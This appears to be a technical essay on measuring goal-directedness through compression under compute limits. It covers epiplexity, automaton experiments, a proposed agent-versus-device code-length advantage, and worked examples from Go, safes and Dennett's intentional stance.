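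Maximum entropy goal-directedness has a similar form, with goal-based policies as the family and uniform guessing as the baseline. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out two limitations of V-information. It limits the time a predictor takes to run, but not the time needed to find it. It also measures only how unpredictable the data are, not how much structure the predictor contains. A huge table that took years to compile therefore counts the same as a one-line rule if both belong to *V* and predict equally well.

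### Dividing the code into structure and noise

Epiplexity puts a time limit on the two-part code. The data *X* are a random variable, meaning a source that produces strings of *n* bits with certain probabilities. In machine learning, one such string is usually a whole dataset. A model is a program that can draw random strings from some distribution and calculate the probability of any given string, each within *T*(*n*) steps. Let *P*\* be the model with the smallest value of

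$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big],$$

or the shortest such model if there is a tie. The epiplexity *S_T*(*X*) is the length of *P*\*, and the *time-bounded entropy* *H_T*(*X*) is its expected log loss. One part measures the structure that the observer can find, and the other measures what still looks random.

For *n* fair coin tosses, the time-bounded entropy is about *n* bits and the epiplexity is tiny, because the best model treats all strings as equally likely. Both are small for a source that produces either 010101… or 101010…. Epiplexity is high only when a long model shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to state the model.

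The total, *S_T* + *H_T*, is at least the Shannon entropy of *X*. It is at most *n* bits plus a constant, because the observer can always use the uniform distribution. The total never rises as *T* grows, because every model that runs within a small budget also runs within a larger one.

Neither part follows this rule on its own. More time may let the observer replace a short, inaccurate model with a long, accurate one, or replace a long list of special cases with a short program that takes longer to run. For neural networks, Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to rise and time-bounded entropy to fall as compute grows, but they found an exception.

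*Conditional* epiplexity is the length of the best model for predicting *Y* when the observer already has *X*. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies it to a program that simulates market crises. A learner that sees only the simulated prices has to discover their regularities. If the learner also gets the program's source code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can fall sharply.

### Random-looking data from a short program

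A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a random seed of *k* bits into a longer string of *n* bits. By definition, no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from truly random bits with more than a small advantage ε, which shrinks faster than one over any power of *k*. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

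Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output *G* of such a generator satisfies

$$n-2-n\varepsilon< H_{\text{Poly}}(G)\le n+c,\qquad S_{\text{Poly}}(G)\le c+n\varepsilon,$$

where *c* is a constant. Almost every bit looks random, and the observer finds almost no structure, even though a short, fast program produced the data.

The proof turns any fast model *P* that predicts the output well into a test that would distinguish the generator's output from truly random strings. For each whole number *j* from 1 to *n*, one can test whether *P* gives a string a probability of at least 2^(−(*n*−*j*)). Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 2^(*n*−*j*) strings pass, and a truly random string passes with probability at most 2^(−*j*). The generator's output can therefore pass with probability at most 2^(−*j*) + ε. Summing over *j* shows that *P* saves at most about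 1 + *n*ε bits compared with giving every string equal probability, so a model longer than that would add more bits than it saved.

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity can be low even when an observer with limited compute might not be able to find the structure. Suppose a pseudorandom generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits. A fast program containing the generator and the right seed can print the output, so the output's time-bounded complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. Levin's version adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time, which is only about 30 bits even if the generator takes a billion steps. But an observer who sees only the output doesn't know the seed, and might have to try 2²⁵⁶ of them.

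Epiplexity avoids the problem because the observer must choose one model for the whole source before seeing a particular string. A model that contains one seed predicts only one of the 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, while a model that averages over all the seeds takes too long to run. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) similarly distinguish whether a short description exists from whether anyone can find it efficiently. They add that an efficient way to recognise compressible data doesn't automatically provide the program that compresses it.

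*Sophistication*, an older measure of structure, stops being useful if one simply adds a time limit. It splits the description of a single string into a program and data for that program, and measures the program's length. The program must halt on all possible data, which rules out a general interpreter because it would run forever on some data. Under a time limit, however, an interpreter with a timeout always halts. It can serve as the program for every string, with everything specific to the string moved into the data, so every string has the same tiny sophistication.

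A similar interpreter limited the agent mixture's lead in the Bayesian test. It is less of a problem for epiplexity, because a model has to assign each string a probability. To do this, an interpreter would have to add up the probabilities of all the data that produce the string, which generally takes too long.

### A weak guarantee of structure

Coin tosses, alternating strings and pseudorandom output all have very low epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources must have more if there are *one-way functions* (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). Under this assumption, there is a sequence of sources in which the epiplexity of the *n*th source grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*.

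The proof uses a function with a secret key of *m* bits. The source draws a random input and outputs it together with the function's value. A model that contains the key can predict the value perfectly, but the value looks random to a fast observer without the key. There are only about 2*m* programs of up to log₂ *m* bits, and each can do well for only a tiny share of the keys. If *m* is large enough, there is at least one key for which none of these programs does well, so the best model for that key must be longer than log₂ *m* bits.

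The guarantee is very weak. In this construction, *n* is about 5*m*, so for a billion-bit string, log₂ *m* is only about 28 bits, while the model that contains the key has about 200 million bits. The true epiplexity could lie anywhere between the two. The proof also doesn't identify a key that works. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth they estimate for some natural data.

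The order of the data also provably matters when the observer has limited compute. In Shannon's theory, predicting *X* and then *Y* takes the same number of bits as predicting *Y* and then *X*. But for an observer limited to polynomial time, predicting *Y* first takes more bits if *Y* is a scrambled version of *X* that is easy to compute but hard to unscramble. The difference grows faster than log *n*.

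Finzi and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment with chess games. They trained neural networks on games written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. Working out the position from the moves is simple, but the reverse is much harder. The position-first format had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, although the gap vanished at small compute budgets. Networks that started with this format were also better, after further training, at evaluating which side was ahead. The games and the players' goal of winning were the same in both formats, so the difference in epiplexity came only from the order.

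### When less time calls for a longer model

In the Game of Life, an observer with enough time can predict a later state by applying the rule repeatedly. An observer with less time does better to learn the patterns that keep appearing, such as blocks that stay still, gliders that move across the grid, and the results of their collisions. Describing these patterns takes many more bits than describing the rule, so the observer with less time needs a longer model.

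Finzi and colleagues base a definition of emergence on this difference. Let Φ be the rule and *X* a random starting state of *n* cells. One observer has a time limit *T*₁, which becomes negligible compared with the other's limit *T*₂ as *n* grows. The system is *epiplexity-emergent* if, for some number of steps *k* that may depend on *n*,

$$S_{T_1}(\Phi(X)\mid X)-S_{T_2}(\Phi(X)\mid X)=\Theta(1),$$
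$$S_{T_1}(\Phi^k(X)\mid X)-S_{T_2}(\Phi^k(X)\mid X)=\omega(1).$$

For a single step, the two observers' models differ in length by at most a constant, but for *k* steps the weaker observer's model is longer by an amount that grows without limit. This definition comes without a proof that the Game of Life meets it. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, define emergence using Kolmogorov complexity and deliberately leave out computing time, so a pattern that saves time without shortening any description makes no difference to their definition.

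Rule 54, a simpler automaton, shows how an observer can use more bits to save time. It is a single row of cells, each on or off, and a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight combinations, so an eight-bit table describes the rule. With a larger table, the observer could look up several steps at once. After *s* steps, a cell depends on 2*s* + 1 starting cells, so the table needs 2^(2*s*+1) bits. The figures below are for 64 steps of a 64-cell row.

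| Steps per lookup | Size of table (bits) | Lookups needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 32 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 131,072 | 512 |

An observer with enough time could calculate the larger tables from the 8-bit rule, so its model would need only the rule and a short procedure. An observer without that time needs the tables themselves in its model. Knowledge of gliders may be a shorter but less exact substitute for the largest tables.

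A model can sometimes run faster without being longer. Sunehag discusses rule 102, in which a cell's next value is the sum of its own value and its right-hand neighbour's, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. After two steps, the neighbour's starting value has been added twice and cancels out, leaving the sum of the cell's own starting value and that of the cell two places to the right. The same cancellation happens each time the number of steps doubles, so after 64 steps a cell's value is the sum of its own starting value and that of the cell 64 places to the right. A very short program can therefore replace 2,080 cell updates with one addition, although it still has to read along the row. Discovering this shortcut may take much more work than using it.

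### The automaton experiment

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on *transformers*, the type of neural network used in language models, and estimated epiplexity from the training runs. They first compared three automaton rules, each 8 bits long, by training networks to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the networks learned quickly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. The networks made no progress on rule 30, so entropy was high and epiplexity low. On rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high.

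The experiment on emergence used 64 steps of rule 54. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others, called *looped* networks, predicted every fourth row up to the final one, 16 in all. This let them break the calculation into short stages, but the extra rows counted towards both their running time and their code length. Versions with two, four or eight stages did no better than direct prediction.

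At low compute budgets, the direct networks gave the shortest total code. As compute grew, their total code length fell and their epiplexity rose. Above a threshold, the looped networks became better, and the total code length and epiplexity of the best model both dropped abruptly.

Finzi and colleagues think the looped networks above the threshold probably learned to apply the rule stage by stage. Below it, looped networks probably lacked the compute to do this, while the direct networks learned to recognise more and more kinds of moving patterns and their collisions. This explanation fits the code lengths, but it is an inference about what the networks learned.

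The result is an exception to the expected rise of epiplexity with compute. Finzi and colleagues consider such exceptions uncommon, because observers rarely have enough compute to simulate the simple process behind the data. For example, simulating the laws of physics might give a much shorter model of natural data, but no real observer could run the simulation.

### What is missing is a goal

None of these definitions refers to goals. The gridworld seeker, which heads for the red balloon, illustrates what epiplexity leaves out. Suppose an observer watches the seeker for 2,000 moves and has only two candidate models: the 48-bit table and a 300-bit planner with a 2-bit goal.

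An observer with time only for lookups must use the table, which leaves about 3,210 bits of apparent noise. If it also has time for the planner's 8,000 evaluations, it can use the planner and goal, with 302 bits of structure and about 730 bits of noise. This shortens the total code from about 3,260 bits to about 1,030. We can't conclude from the 302 bits that the model contains a goal, since a 302-bit model of the weather could give the same numbers.

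The change in epiplexity as compute grows doesn't reveal a goal either. In chess, as in Go, only an observer with enormous amounts of compute could run the short exhaustive planner. A weaker observer would need something like the network of tens of millions of parameters in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. In Dennett's Game of Life example, by contrast, the stronger observer simulates the cells, while the weaker one predicts the moves from the goal of winning.

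Measuring goal-directedness would still require comparing the best agent model with the best device model, here by total code length among models that run within *T*. The models would encode the system's moves given its inputs, as in conditional epiplexity. Comparing model lengths alone would not be enough, because a shorter model may leave more noise to encode.

Work-bounded complexity includes something like a goal, because an evaluator scores a system's outputs and any output with a high enough score counts as a success. The measure therefore resembles the first part of Kosoy's, the complexity of the simplest policy that does as well as the observed one, but with a limit on computation. However, whoever sets the task supplies the evaluator. An observer of an unfamiliar system would have to infer the goal from the system's behaviour and add the length of the goal's description, in bits,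 to the total.

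## A definition with an explicit compute budget

The five measures differ in what the observer should predict and in the baseline the prediction has to beat. Only epiplexity sets a fixed time limit on every model, but its definition does not include a goal.

| Measure | What the observer predicts | Baseline | Cost of planning | Where computation counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agent test | Moves, given inputs | A mixture of devices | Free for agents | Speed prior, for devices only |
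| MEG | Moves, given inputs | Uniform guessing | Free | Nowhere |
| Kosoy's score | Nothing; it asks how hard the system's success is to match | The simplest policy that does as well | Charged to that policy (first version) | Weights on time and memory (first version) |
| Statistical complexity | The whole future | None | No planner | Memory, as a result and not a limit |
| Epiplexity | Data from a source | None | No planner | Time limit on every model |

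### Two code lengths and their difference

The definition below combines parts of these measures. None of their authors proposed it or derived the results about it that follow.

An observer has a record of a system's inputs *x* and moves *y*, and a budget of *T* steps per prediction. A model fits the budget if, at each point in the record, it can both draw a next move at random and calculate the probability of any given move within *T* steps. A device model *d* is a program of |*d*| bits that does this directly. An agent model runs a planner *p* on a goal *u*, allows for some slips, and gives the moves the probability *p_u*(*y*|*x*). The *advantage at budget T* is the best device's code length minus the best agent's:

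$$A_T=\min_{d}\big(|d|-\log_2 d(y\mid x)\big)-\min_{u}\big(|p|+|u|-\log_2 p_u(y\mid x)\big),$$

where both minima cover only models that fit the budget. If *A_T* is positive, the goal shortens the description of what the system did. Dividing by the number of moves gives the saving per prediction.

The definition takes its time limit and two-part code from epiplexity, its device baseline from the Bayesian test, its error-prone planner from MEG, and its penalty for the goal's length from Kosoy. Small automata, from computational mechanics, are one possible class of devices. Agent and device models can both consult a map of the environment, whose length isn't counted. *Goal-directedness*, an essay on explaining the behaviour of imperfect agents, points out that a world model common to all the explanations adds the same length to each, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

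### The choice of devices decides the answer

If the devices include every program that runs within *T* steps, the interpreter argument applies again. Every agent model is also a device, longer only by the *c* bits of instructions for running the planner on the goal, so *A_T* ≤ *c* for every system, record and budget. Even a chess champion can score no higher than a few bits. Unlike a speed prior, a fixed budget doesn't penalize the interpreter for running time within the limit.

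The advantage can't fall far below zero either, if goals may refer to the system's own moves. A probabilistic version of the imitation goal scores each move by the logarithm of the probability a given device assigns to it. A Boltzmann planner with β = 1 then reproduces the device's probabilities exactly. The planner doesn't have to look ahead, because the probabilities of the next moves add up to 1, which makes the softened maximum of their scores log 1, or zero. This goal is only slightly longer than the device, and with four possible moves it takes about four times as long to run. An observer with that much time can therefore always find an agent model that takes at most |*p*| bits more than the device, plus a constant.

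With no restrictions on devices or goals, *A_T* lies between roughly −|*p*| and *c* for every system, including a champion and a stone. Three obvious ways to repair the definition are to use a narrower class of devices, to stop counting the planner's text against the agent side, or to stop counting the planner's running time against it.

### Naming a class of devices

Orseau and colleagues used the narrower class when they compared balloon goals with tables of 24 entries. The saving depends heavily on the choice of table. For the gridworld seeker, the goal saved 294 bits over 200 moves compared with a 24-entry table. A table that lists the best move from each of the hundred cells takes 200 bits and gives the same predictions as the goal, so the saving falls to 198 bits. A longer record increases the saving over the 24-entry table but not over the hundred-cell table.

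The position table works for only one map. If the seeker makes its 2,000 moves across ten different maps, the observer needs ten tables, or 2,000 bits, to describe the moves by position, but still only 2 bits to describe them by the goal. Using the goal saves 1,998 bits, and the saving grows with each new map. So even with simple tables as the baseline, a record from many environments is better evidence of a goal than an equally long record from one.

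The devices in a class could be trained models instead of tables. Finzi and colleagues mention that one could replace their time limit with another restriction, such as allowing only the models that a given training procedure can reach with a given neural network architecture. That class would be a much stronger baseline than tables, and for many systems a more realistic one. But someone has to choose the class, and a weak one will make almost any competent system look goal-directed.

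### A planner in writing

A less arbitrary fix still treats every program that fits the budget as a device, but no longer counts the length of the planner's text against the agent side, which removes |*p*| from the formula. Conditional epiplexity already allows something similar, since the observer may start with a fixed text.

The most this can save is the length of the text. To prove it, take the best goal *u*, whose agent model now costs |*u*| − log₂ *p_u*(*y*|*x*). Put the planner's text in front of it, with *c* bits of joining instructions. The result is a device with the same predictions and a code length of

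$$|p|+|u|+c-\log_2 p_u(y\mid x).$$

The best device needs no more than that, so *A_T* ≤ |*p*| + *c*. (Strictly, the device needs a slightly larger time budget to read its own copy of the text.) The proof doesn't require *p* to be a planner, so the same bound holds for a dictionary or a weather model.

With a planner of 300 bits, the seeker on one map still has an advantage of 198 bits, since the position table takes fewer bits than a copy of the planner. On ten maps, the copy takes fewer bits, and the advantage is about 300 bits. The advantage is the same on a thousand maps, so the advantage per move shrinks towards zero as the number of maps grows, however purposeful the seeker is.

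A longer text raises the limit, and a text can replace computation. AlphaZero learned to play from the rules and a learning algorithm, without human games, and Finzi and colleagues stress that both are simple to describe. An observer with time to repeat the training would gain little from receiving the finished weights, while one without that time could save up to their full length. But the weights already contain most of a particular way of playing, so they would help predict any program that plays similarly, whether or not a goal was involved. The observer therefore has to fix the text before watching the system, and the text has to be a planner that accepts any goal.

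### A planner that takes no time

The limit disappears if the agent side can call the planner as a subroutine whose steps don't count towards *T*. Suppose a system opens safes, each of which has a 40-bit combination and displays a scrambled version of it. Anyone can scramble a guess and compare it with the display, but assume that nobody can recover the combination faster than by trying guesses. The system opens every safe on the first attempt.

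The goal "open the safe" is short to state, and the free planner finds each combination, so the agent model predicts every move. A device with time for only 1,024 trials per safe has one chance in 2³⁰ of finding the combination, so it loses 30 bits on each safe. Over 1,000 safes, the advantage is about 30,000 bits, and it grows with each additional safe. This result depends on requiring a model to sample moves as well as assign them probabilities. A program that only had to rate a given combination could check it against the display and assign it nearly all the probability, even though it could not have produced that combination beforehand.

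Complexity theory suggests that such gaps are common. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes in a footnote that simulating an environment that the agent only partly observes takes polynomial time, but finding a nearly optimal policy for it is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems have no polynomial-time solution. *Goal-directedness* also proposes measuring the complexity of each part of an explanation relative to an oracle that computes the preceding parts, which leaves out the work of computing those parts.

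The free planner needs two restrictions. Devices can't call it, because they would then include the agent models again. A single evaluation of the goal must also fit within *T*. Otherwise, a goal could contain a device too slow for the observer, and the planner would run it without counting that computation against the observer's budget.

More planning also doesn't always improve prediction. A perfect Go planner rates all moves in a lost position as equally bad, so it predicts that a player who wants to win will choose among them at random. A human champion would instead look for the move most likely to confuse the opponent. The observer therefore needs planners of different strengths, which it also needs to describe a weak player.

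Of the three repairs, I expect the free planner to come closest to the everyday idea of goal-directedness, because it counts how much thinking the goal saves the observer. However, no real observer has such a planner. The version with a named class of devices is the only one for which anyone has calculated a result.

### Moves or results

*A_T* counts only the moves, but an observer could calculate the same difference for results, which are often easier to predict. Results contain very few bits. If a chess master wins 99% of games, encoding the winner takes 0.08 bits a game on average, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip, so knowing how often the master wins saves 0.92 bits. If the master makes 40 moves in a game, with about 40 legal options each time, those moves contain up to 213 bits, and a planner that can only rule out half of the options saves 40 of them. Code length measures how much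 a goal helps with prediction, but it doesn't measure how useful the predictions are. Someone betting on the game would much rather know the likely winner, even though that saves fewer bits.

A goal also helps little when the observer predicts only results. "The master wins" is as short as "the master wants to win", predicts the result equally well and needs no planner, so the goal's advantage is about zero. The goal becomes useful when the observer can derive many different moves from it, such as an exchange of pieces, a retreat or a sacrifice, each of which would otherwise need its own rule.

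An observer can also describe behaviour at a level between single moves and final results. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can change when a decision or a target is described as a choice between two options instead of many. *A_T* can change in the same way. An observer who records only whether each chess move captures a piece has much less to predict, and knowing the goal may help more or less than it does in predicting the full move. The device and agent models have to predict the same description of the behaviour, which the observer should choose before comparing the models.

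### The losing player and the trapped wasp

A goal predicts a system's behaviour poorly when the system is bad at achieving it. *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a sugar-water trap. Wanting sugar explains the wasp's behaviour fairly well, but wanting to be in the trap explains it better. Similarly, if a chess player loses most games to a stronger opponent, the hypothesis that the player is trying to lose may explain the games better than the hypothesis that the player is trying to win.

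The essay's remedy is to add the agent's limits to the explanation. A weak chess program may examine only a certain number of positions per move and judge them by counting pieces. It may also falsely believe, for example, that its two knights aren't interchangeable, and so fail to recognise a winning position it has stored with the knights swapped. The wasp wants to take food back to its nest and overestimates its chances of escaping the trap.

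In the definition, these limits become settings *m* of the planner, and the agent's code length becomes

$$\min_{u,m}\big(|u|+|m|-\log_2 p_{u,m}(y\mid x)\big).$$

A search depth between 1 and 64 takes 6 bits, and a rough scale of piece values might take 20. If together they save a tenth of a bit per move, the total saving reaches 26 bits after 260 moves and offsets their length. A long record of a poor player who wants to win can then give a large advantage, even though the player seldom wins. Arghal and colleagues report that for language models, too, a measure that accounts for capabilities gives results distinct from performance, and that it generalises across tasks.

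An explanation may fit behaviour because of its settings rather than its goal. *Goal-directedness* conjectures that an explanation can fit any behaviour almost perfectly if just one of its parts is complicated enough, whether that part is the agent's picture of the world, its goal, the limits on its knowledge or the limits on its reasoning. The essay gives arguments for some of these cases but no general proof. Putting the whole policy in the settings does not raise *A_T*, because those settings need about as long a code as a device that contains the policy. Still, a positive advantage might owe more to the settings than to the goal. To check, the observer can keep the settings, replace the goal with one that values everything equally, and see how much the code length rises. A very small rise would mean that the goal contributed little to the advantage.

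### A stone, a thermostat and a Go network

Newton's laws give a short, fast device model of a falling stone. A planner whose goal is to minimise *action* predicts the same parabola. Action is the stone's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the journey, and the stone follows the path with the smallest action of all those between two points that take a given time. The two descriptions are about equally long, so the advantage is close to zero even when the computation used for planning isn't counted. This agrees with the ordinary judgement that a stone isn't goal-directed, and with the remark in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock.

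McGregor and colleagues cite textbook authors who count simple feedback systems, such as thermostats and guided torpedoes, as agents, and philosophers who reject this. A rule and a goal describe a thermostat about equally simply, so *A_T* is again about zero. This supports the sceptics, but it also explains why describing a thermostat by its goal seems harmless. A building controller would be different. If the right setting depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether a window is open, a table of when to heat needs 1,024 entries, while the goal stays the same.

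The Go network chooses each move from the current position alone, and most people would say it plays to win. Its lack of memory does not affect *A_T*, but the length of the record does. Suppose the network always plays its top-rated move, its weights take 32 million bits, and the observer has time to run it. A small set of rules of thumb takes 10,000 bits and loses 6 bits a move. A modest planner that has the goal of winning and fits the budget takes 5,000 bits and loses 5 bits a move.

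| Model | 100,000 moves | 10 million moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of thumb | 610,000 bits | 60.01 million bits |
| Copy of the network | 32 million bits | 32 million bits |
| Planner and goal | 505,000 bits | 50.005 million bits |
| Advantage of the goal | 105,000 bits | −18.005 million bits |

The goal gives the shortest description for the first 6.4 million moves, or roughly 50,000 games. After that, a copy of the network is shorter. The observer could put the network's weights into the planner's settings, which would bring the advantage back to about zero, but the goal would no longer help predict the moves. The definition departs from ordinary judgement here, because few people would stop saying that the network plays to win just because someone had a copy of it.

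## How the measure changes as the observer's compute grows

In the Go example, the verdict changed with the length of the record while the observer's budget stayed the same. A larger budget can also change the verdict. Extra time only adds to the models the observer can run, so neither of the two code lengths in *A_T* can rise as *T* grows. Their difference rises when the extra time lets the observer run a better planner, and falls when it lets the observer run a better device.

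### A curve for an invented system

Suppose a system makes 10,000 choices among four actions, which take 20,000 bits to list. The figures here are all invented. The devices are lookup tables and exact simulations of the system's mechanism, and goals may refer only to outcomes. The observer has three models:

- a 48-bit reflex table that is right half the time and takes ten steps per prediction;
- a planner with a goal, 520 bits together, that is right 90% of the time and takes 10,000 steps;
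- a simulation of 5,000 bits that is always right but takes a million times as many steps as the planner, or 10 billion.

When a model is wrong, the other three actions are equally likely. The table then loses 1 bit on each choice it gets right and 2.58 on each it gets wrong, an average of 1.79. Over 10,000 choices, its total code length is 17,973 bits. The planner loses an average of 0.627 bits per choice, and its total code length is 6,795 bits. An observer without enough compute to run the planner can't use a goal to predict choices, so its agent model gives all four actions equal probability.

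| Steps per prediction | Best device (bits) | Best agent model (bits) | Advantage of the goal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 10,000 | 17,973 | 20,000 | −2,027 |
| 10,000 to 10 billion | 17,973 | 6,795 | 11,178 |
| Over 10 billion | 5,000 | 6,795 | −1,795 |

The goal helps over a millionfold range of budgets and hurts outside it. The range depends on the length of the record. The planner needs about 405 choices to make up for its longer description and overtake the table, and the simulation needs about 7,140 to overtake the planner. If the mechanism took 5 million bits to describe instead of 5,000, the simulation would need about 8 million choices to overtake the planner. On any shorter record, the goal would keep its lead over the simulation even with unlimited computation.

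The simulation has the shorter total only because it predicts the planner's errors. If the system instead slipped at random, nothing in its mechanism would reveal when, and the simulation would need as many extra bits for the slips as the planner does. Its total would then be 11,275 bits. That is 4,480 bits more than the goal-based total, and the gap would stay the same at any budget and for any longer record.

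With more models to choose from, the curve can rise and fall repeatedly, and it can end above zero. Suppose the observer can also run a 4,000-bit network that is right 95% of the time and takes a hundred times as long as the planner. Once the budget allows for this network, the advantage drops from 11,178 bits to about 860. A deeper search with the same planner might take a hundred times longer still and be right 97% of the time, which would raise the advantage to about 4,720 bits. Once the budget allows for the simulation, the advantage would fall to its final value of about 2,060 bits.

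The experiment with the blob and the ball shows one reason why a goal can help only some observers. McGregor and Chrisley stipulate that the ball's release angle and speed determine which chute it comes through, but the ball first crosses a slope so rugged that the list of angles and speeds for each chute has no visible pattern. "The blob ends up under the ball's chute" is much shorter than that list. If releasing the ball to the left always sent it down the left chute, a rule about the release would be just as short, and the observer wouldn't need to mention where the ball ends up. Yet the blob heads for the correct chute before the ball comes out, so it must somehow work out what the observer can't. McGregor and Chrisley leave open how an observer's limits relate to the abilities of the systems it understands in terms of goals.

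### What a free planner is worth in the end

The measure doesn't count the planner's text or running time as part of the agent model. The planner can save any number of bits for an observer without enough compute to run it. Once the observer has enough compute, the saving is at most a constant.

To prove this, take a finite record and a planner *p* that always finishes. A larger budget admits goals that take longer to evaluate, so the best goal may change as *T* grows. But a goal whose description is longer than the best total so far can't improve on that total. Only finitely many goals are short enough to matter, so from some budget onwards the best one is a fixed goal *u*. The planner needs some finite number of steps to predict from *u*. When *T* exceeds that number, with a little to spare, a device can contain the planner's text, the goal and *c* bits of instructions for joining them.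 It makes the same predictions as the agent model, so

$$A_T\;\le\;\big(|p|+|u|+c-\log_2 p_u(y\mid x)\big)-\big(|u|-\log_2 p_u(y\mid x)\big)\;=\;|p|+c.$$

The limit doesn't depend on how long the record is or how well the goal fits.

The system that opens safes with 40-bit combinations shows how the saving shrinks toward this limit. With time for 2^*b* random guesses, a device finds a combination with probability 2^(*b*−40), so it loses 40 − *b* bits per safe. Over 1,000 safes, the free planner saves about 30,000 bits when the budget allows 2¹⁰ guesses, 20,000 at 2²⁰ and 10,000 at 2³⁰. Each doubling of the budget removes 1,000 bits. At 2⁴⁰ guesses, the device can try every combination, and the saving is only the length of the search program, perhaps 300 bits. For this system, reducing the budget never lowers the saving, which fits Kosoy's expectation that increasing the penalty on computation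 lowers a score by at most a constant.

Without a time limit, a free planner is only a text the observer may consult. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez measure what such a text contributes in the standard way, using the *conditional Kolmogorov complexity* *K*(*S*|*R*), which is the length of the shortest program that prints *S* when given *R*. The difference *K*(*S*) − *K*(*S*|*R*) is the information that *R* contains about *S*, and it can't exceed the length of *R* by more than a constant. A 300-bit planner can therefore save 30,000 bits on the safes only because it also saves the observer a search.

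### Observers too weak to plan

At the low end of the curve, the observer has too little compute to run its planner. *The Teleological Stance*, a lecture on how infants recognise goals, explains why this prevents it from recognising a goal. Someone who plans starts with a goal and looks for the best available means, while someone who tracks another's goal starts with the means and looks for an outcome that they are the best way to reach. Both have to know which means are best. The lecture concludes that for correct results, the observer's skill at detecting good choices should match the agent's skill at making them. Infants may use rough substitutes for the full calculation, such as comparing path lengths or counting steps.

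When there are few options, recognising a good action can't be much easier than finding one. An observer that can rate any single action in *t* steps can rate all *k* of them in *kt* steps and pick the best. Finding the best of four actions therefore takes at most four times as many steps as recognising it, and finding the best move in Go takes at most a few hundred times as many. The safes are different because each has about a trillion possible combinations, and checking one is easy. Being able to check a combination doesn't count under the definition, since a model must also be able to produce the moves it predicts.

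When AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, Lee could predict its moves only by asking what a rational opponent who wanted to win would do. Bridewell recounts in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* that one move surprised Lee because it looked irrational. If an observer predicting with a weak planner gives such a move a probability of one in a thousand, it loses about 10 bits, whereas guessing evenly among 250 legal moves would lose only about 8. An observer that sees enough of these moves does best to raise the slip rate it assumes until its model is little better than guessing. The stronger player then looks aimless from move to move, although the observer may still be sure who will win.

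*Relative Abstracted Agency*, a forum post, orders methods of prediction by how powerful the observer is compared with the system. An amateur watching a strong chess program can use its goal to predict the result, but not the moves. A player close to the program's level can ask what they would do in its place, and one who knows it well can also allow for its weaknesses. People predict a jellyfish's behavior by treating it as a mechanism, and an observer with unlimited computation could simulate everything. On this account, goals matter most when the system outclasses the observer. That holds for predicting results, but goals help little in predicting individual moves when the observer has little compute, because it needs some ability to plan before it can use a goal to predict what the system will do next.

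### A pattern that needs a key

Some patterns can't be detected at any practical budget. A *pseudorandom function* is a fast function with a secret key. Without the key, no polynomial-time observer can distinguish its outputs from random ones, even after choosing the inputs. Suppose a system applies such a function to each observation and uses the output to select one of four actions. To an observer without the key, each action looks uniformly random and takes about 2 bits to encode. Neither a goal model nor a device model helps, so the advantage is about zero. It stays near zero for an observer who has the key, because both models can then use the function to predict the actions equally well.

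The formula for *A_T* gives this result only with a correction, because the models it minimizes over include one that happens to contain the right key. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity and Dennett's criterion for patterns share this feature. Dennett notes that a computer's "random" numbers aren't really random, because a small subroutine produces them. The correction, which epiplexity also uses, is to choose the models before drawing the key and then average the code lengths over all keys. A model can still search for the key during observation, but only within the budget.

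With this correction, encryption can hide a goal completely. Suppose the invented system's four actions are numbered from 0 to 3, and it encrypts each choice by adding an output of a pseudorandom function and keeping the remainder after division by 4. The function takes 2,000 bits to describe and the key has 256 bits. Suppose also that no method finds the key faster than trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

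At any budget far below that, every model needs about 20,000 bits and the advantage is about zero. An observer that can try every key needs 2,256 more bits for each model than it did without encryption, which brings the planner to 9,051 bits and the simulation to 7,256. This observer can also easily run the simulation's 10 billion steps, so the advantage goes from about zero to −1,795 without ever being positive. If someone gives the observer the function and its key in advance, the original curve returns, with its peak of 11,178 bits, although the system and the budget are the same and only the observer's knowledge has changed.

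### The Martian who needs no goals

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considers an observer with practically unlimited computation. Robert Nozick had suggested imagining Martians to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. These Martians follow Wall Street particle by particle and predict, days ahead, which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. If having beliefs just means that others need the intentional stance to predict you, people have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view. Dennett had defined intentional systems relative to an observer in 1971, but here he finds it intolerable that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one.

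*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a short essay, suggests that agency is often just the observer's failure to predict, and that a perfect predictor would see people as automatons, a conclusion Dennett resists. But failure to predict isn't enough for a positive advantage. Nobody can predict a fair coin, and its advantage is zero at every budget. A goal gives a positive advantage only where a planner succeeds and the devices available to the observer do worse.

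Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real, objective pattern, however good their predictions were. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords would move as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors. But they wouldn't see that the market would have carried on in the same way if he had placed the order with any of countless other movements, or if someone else had placed it.

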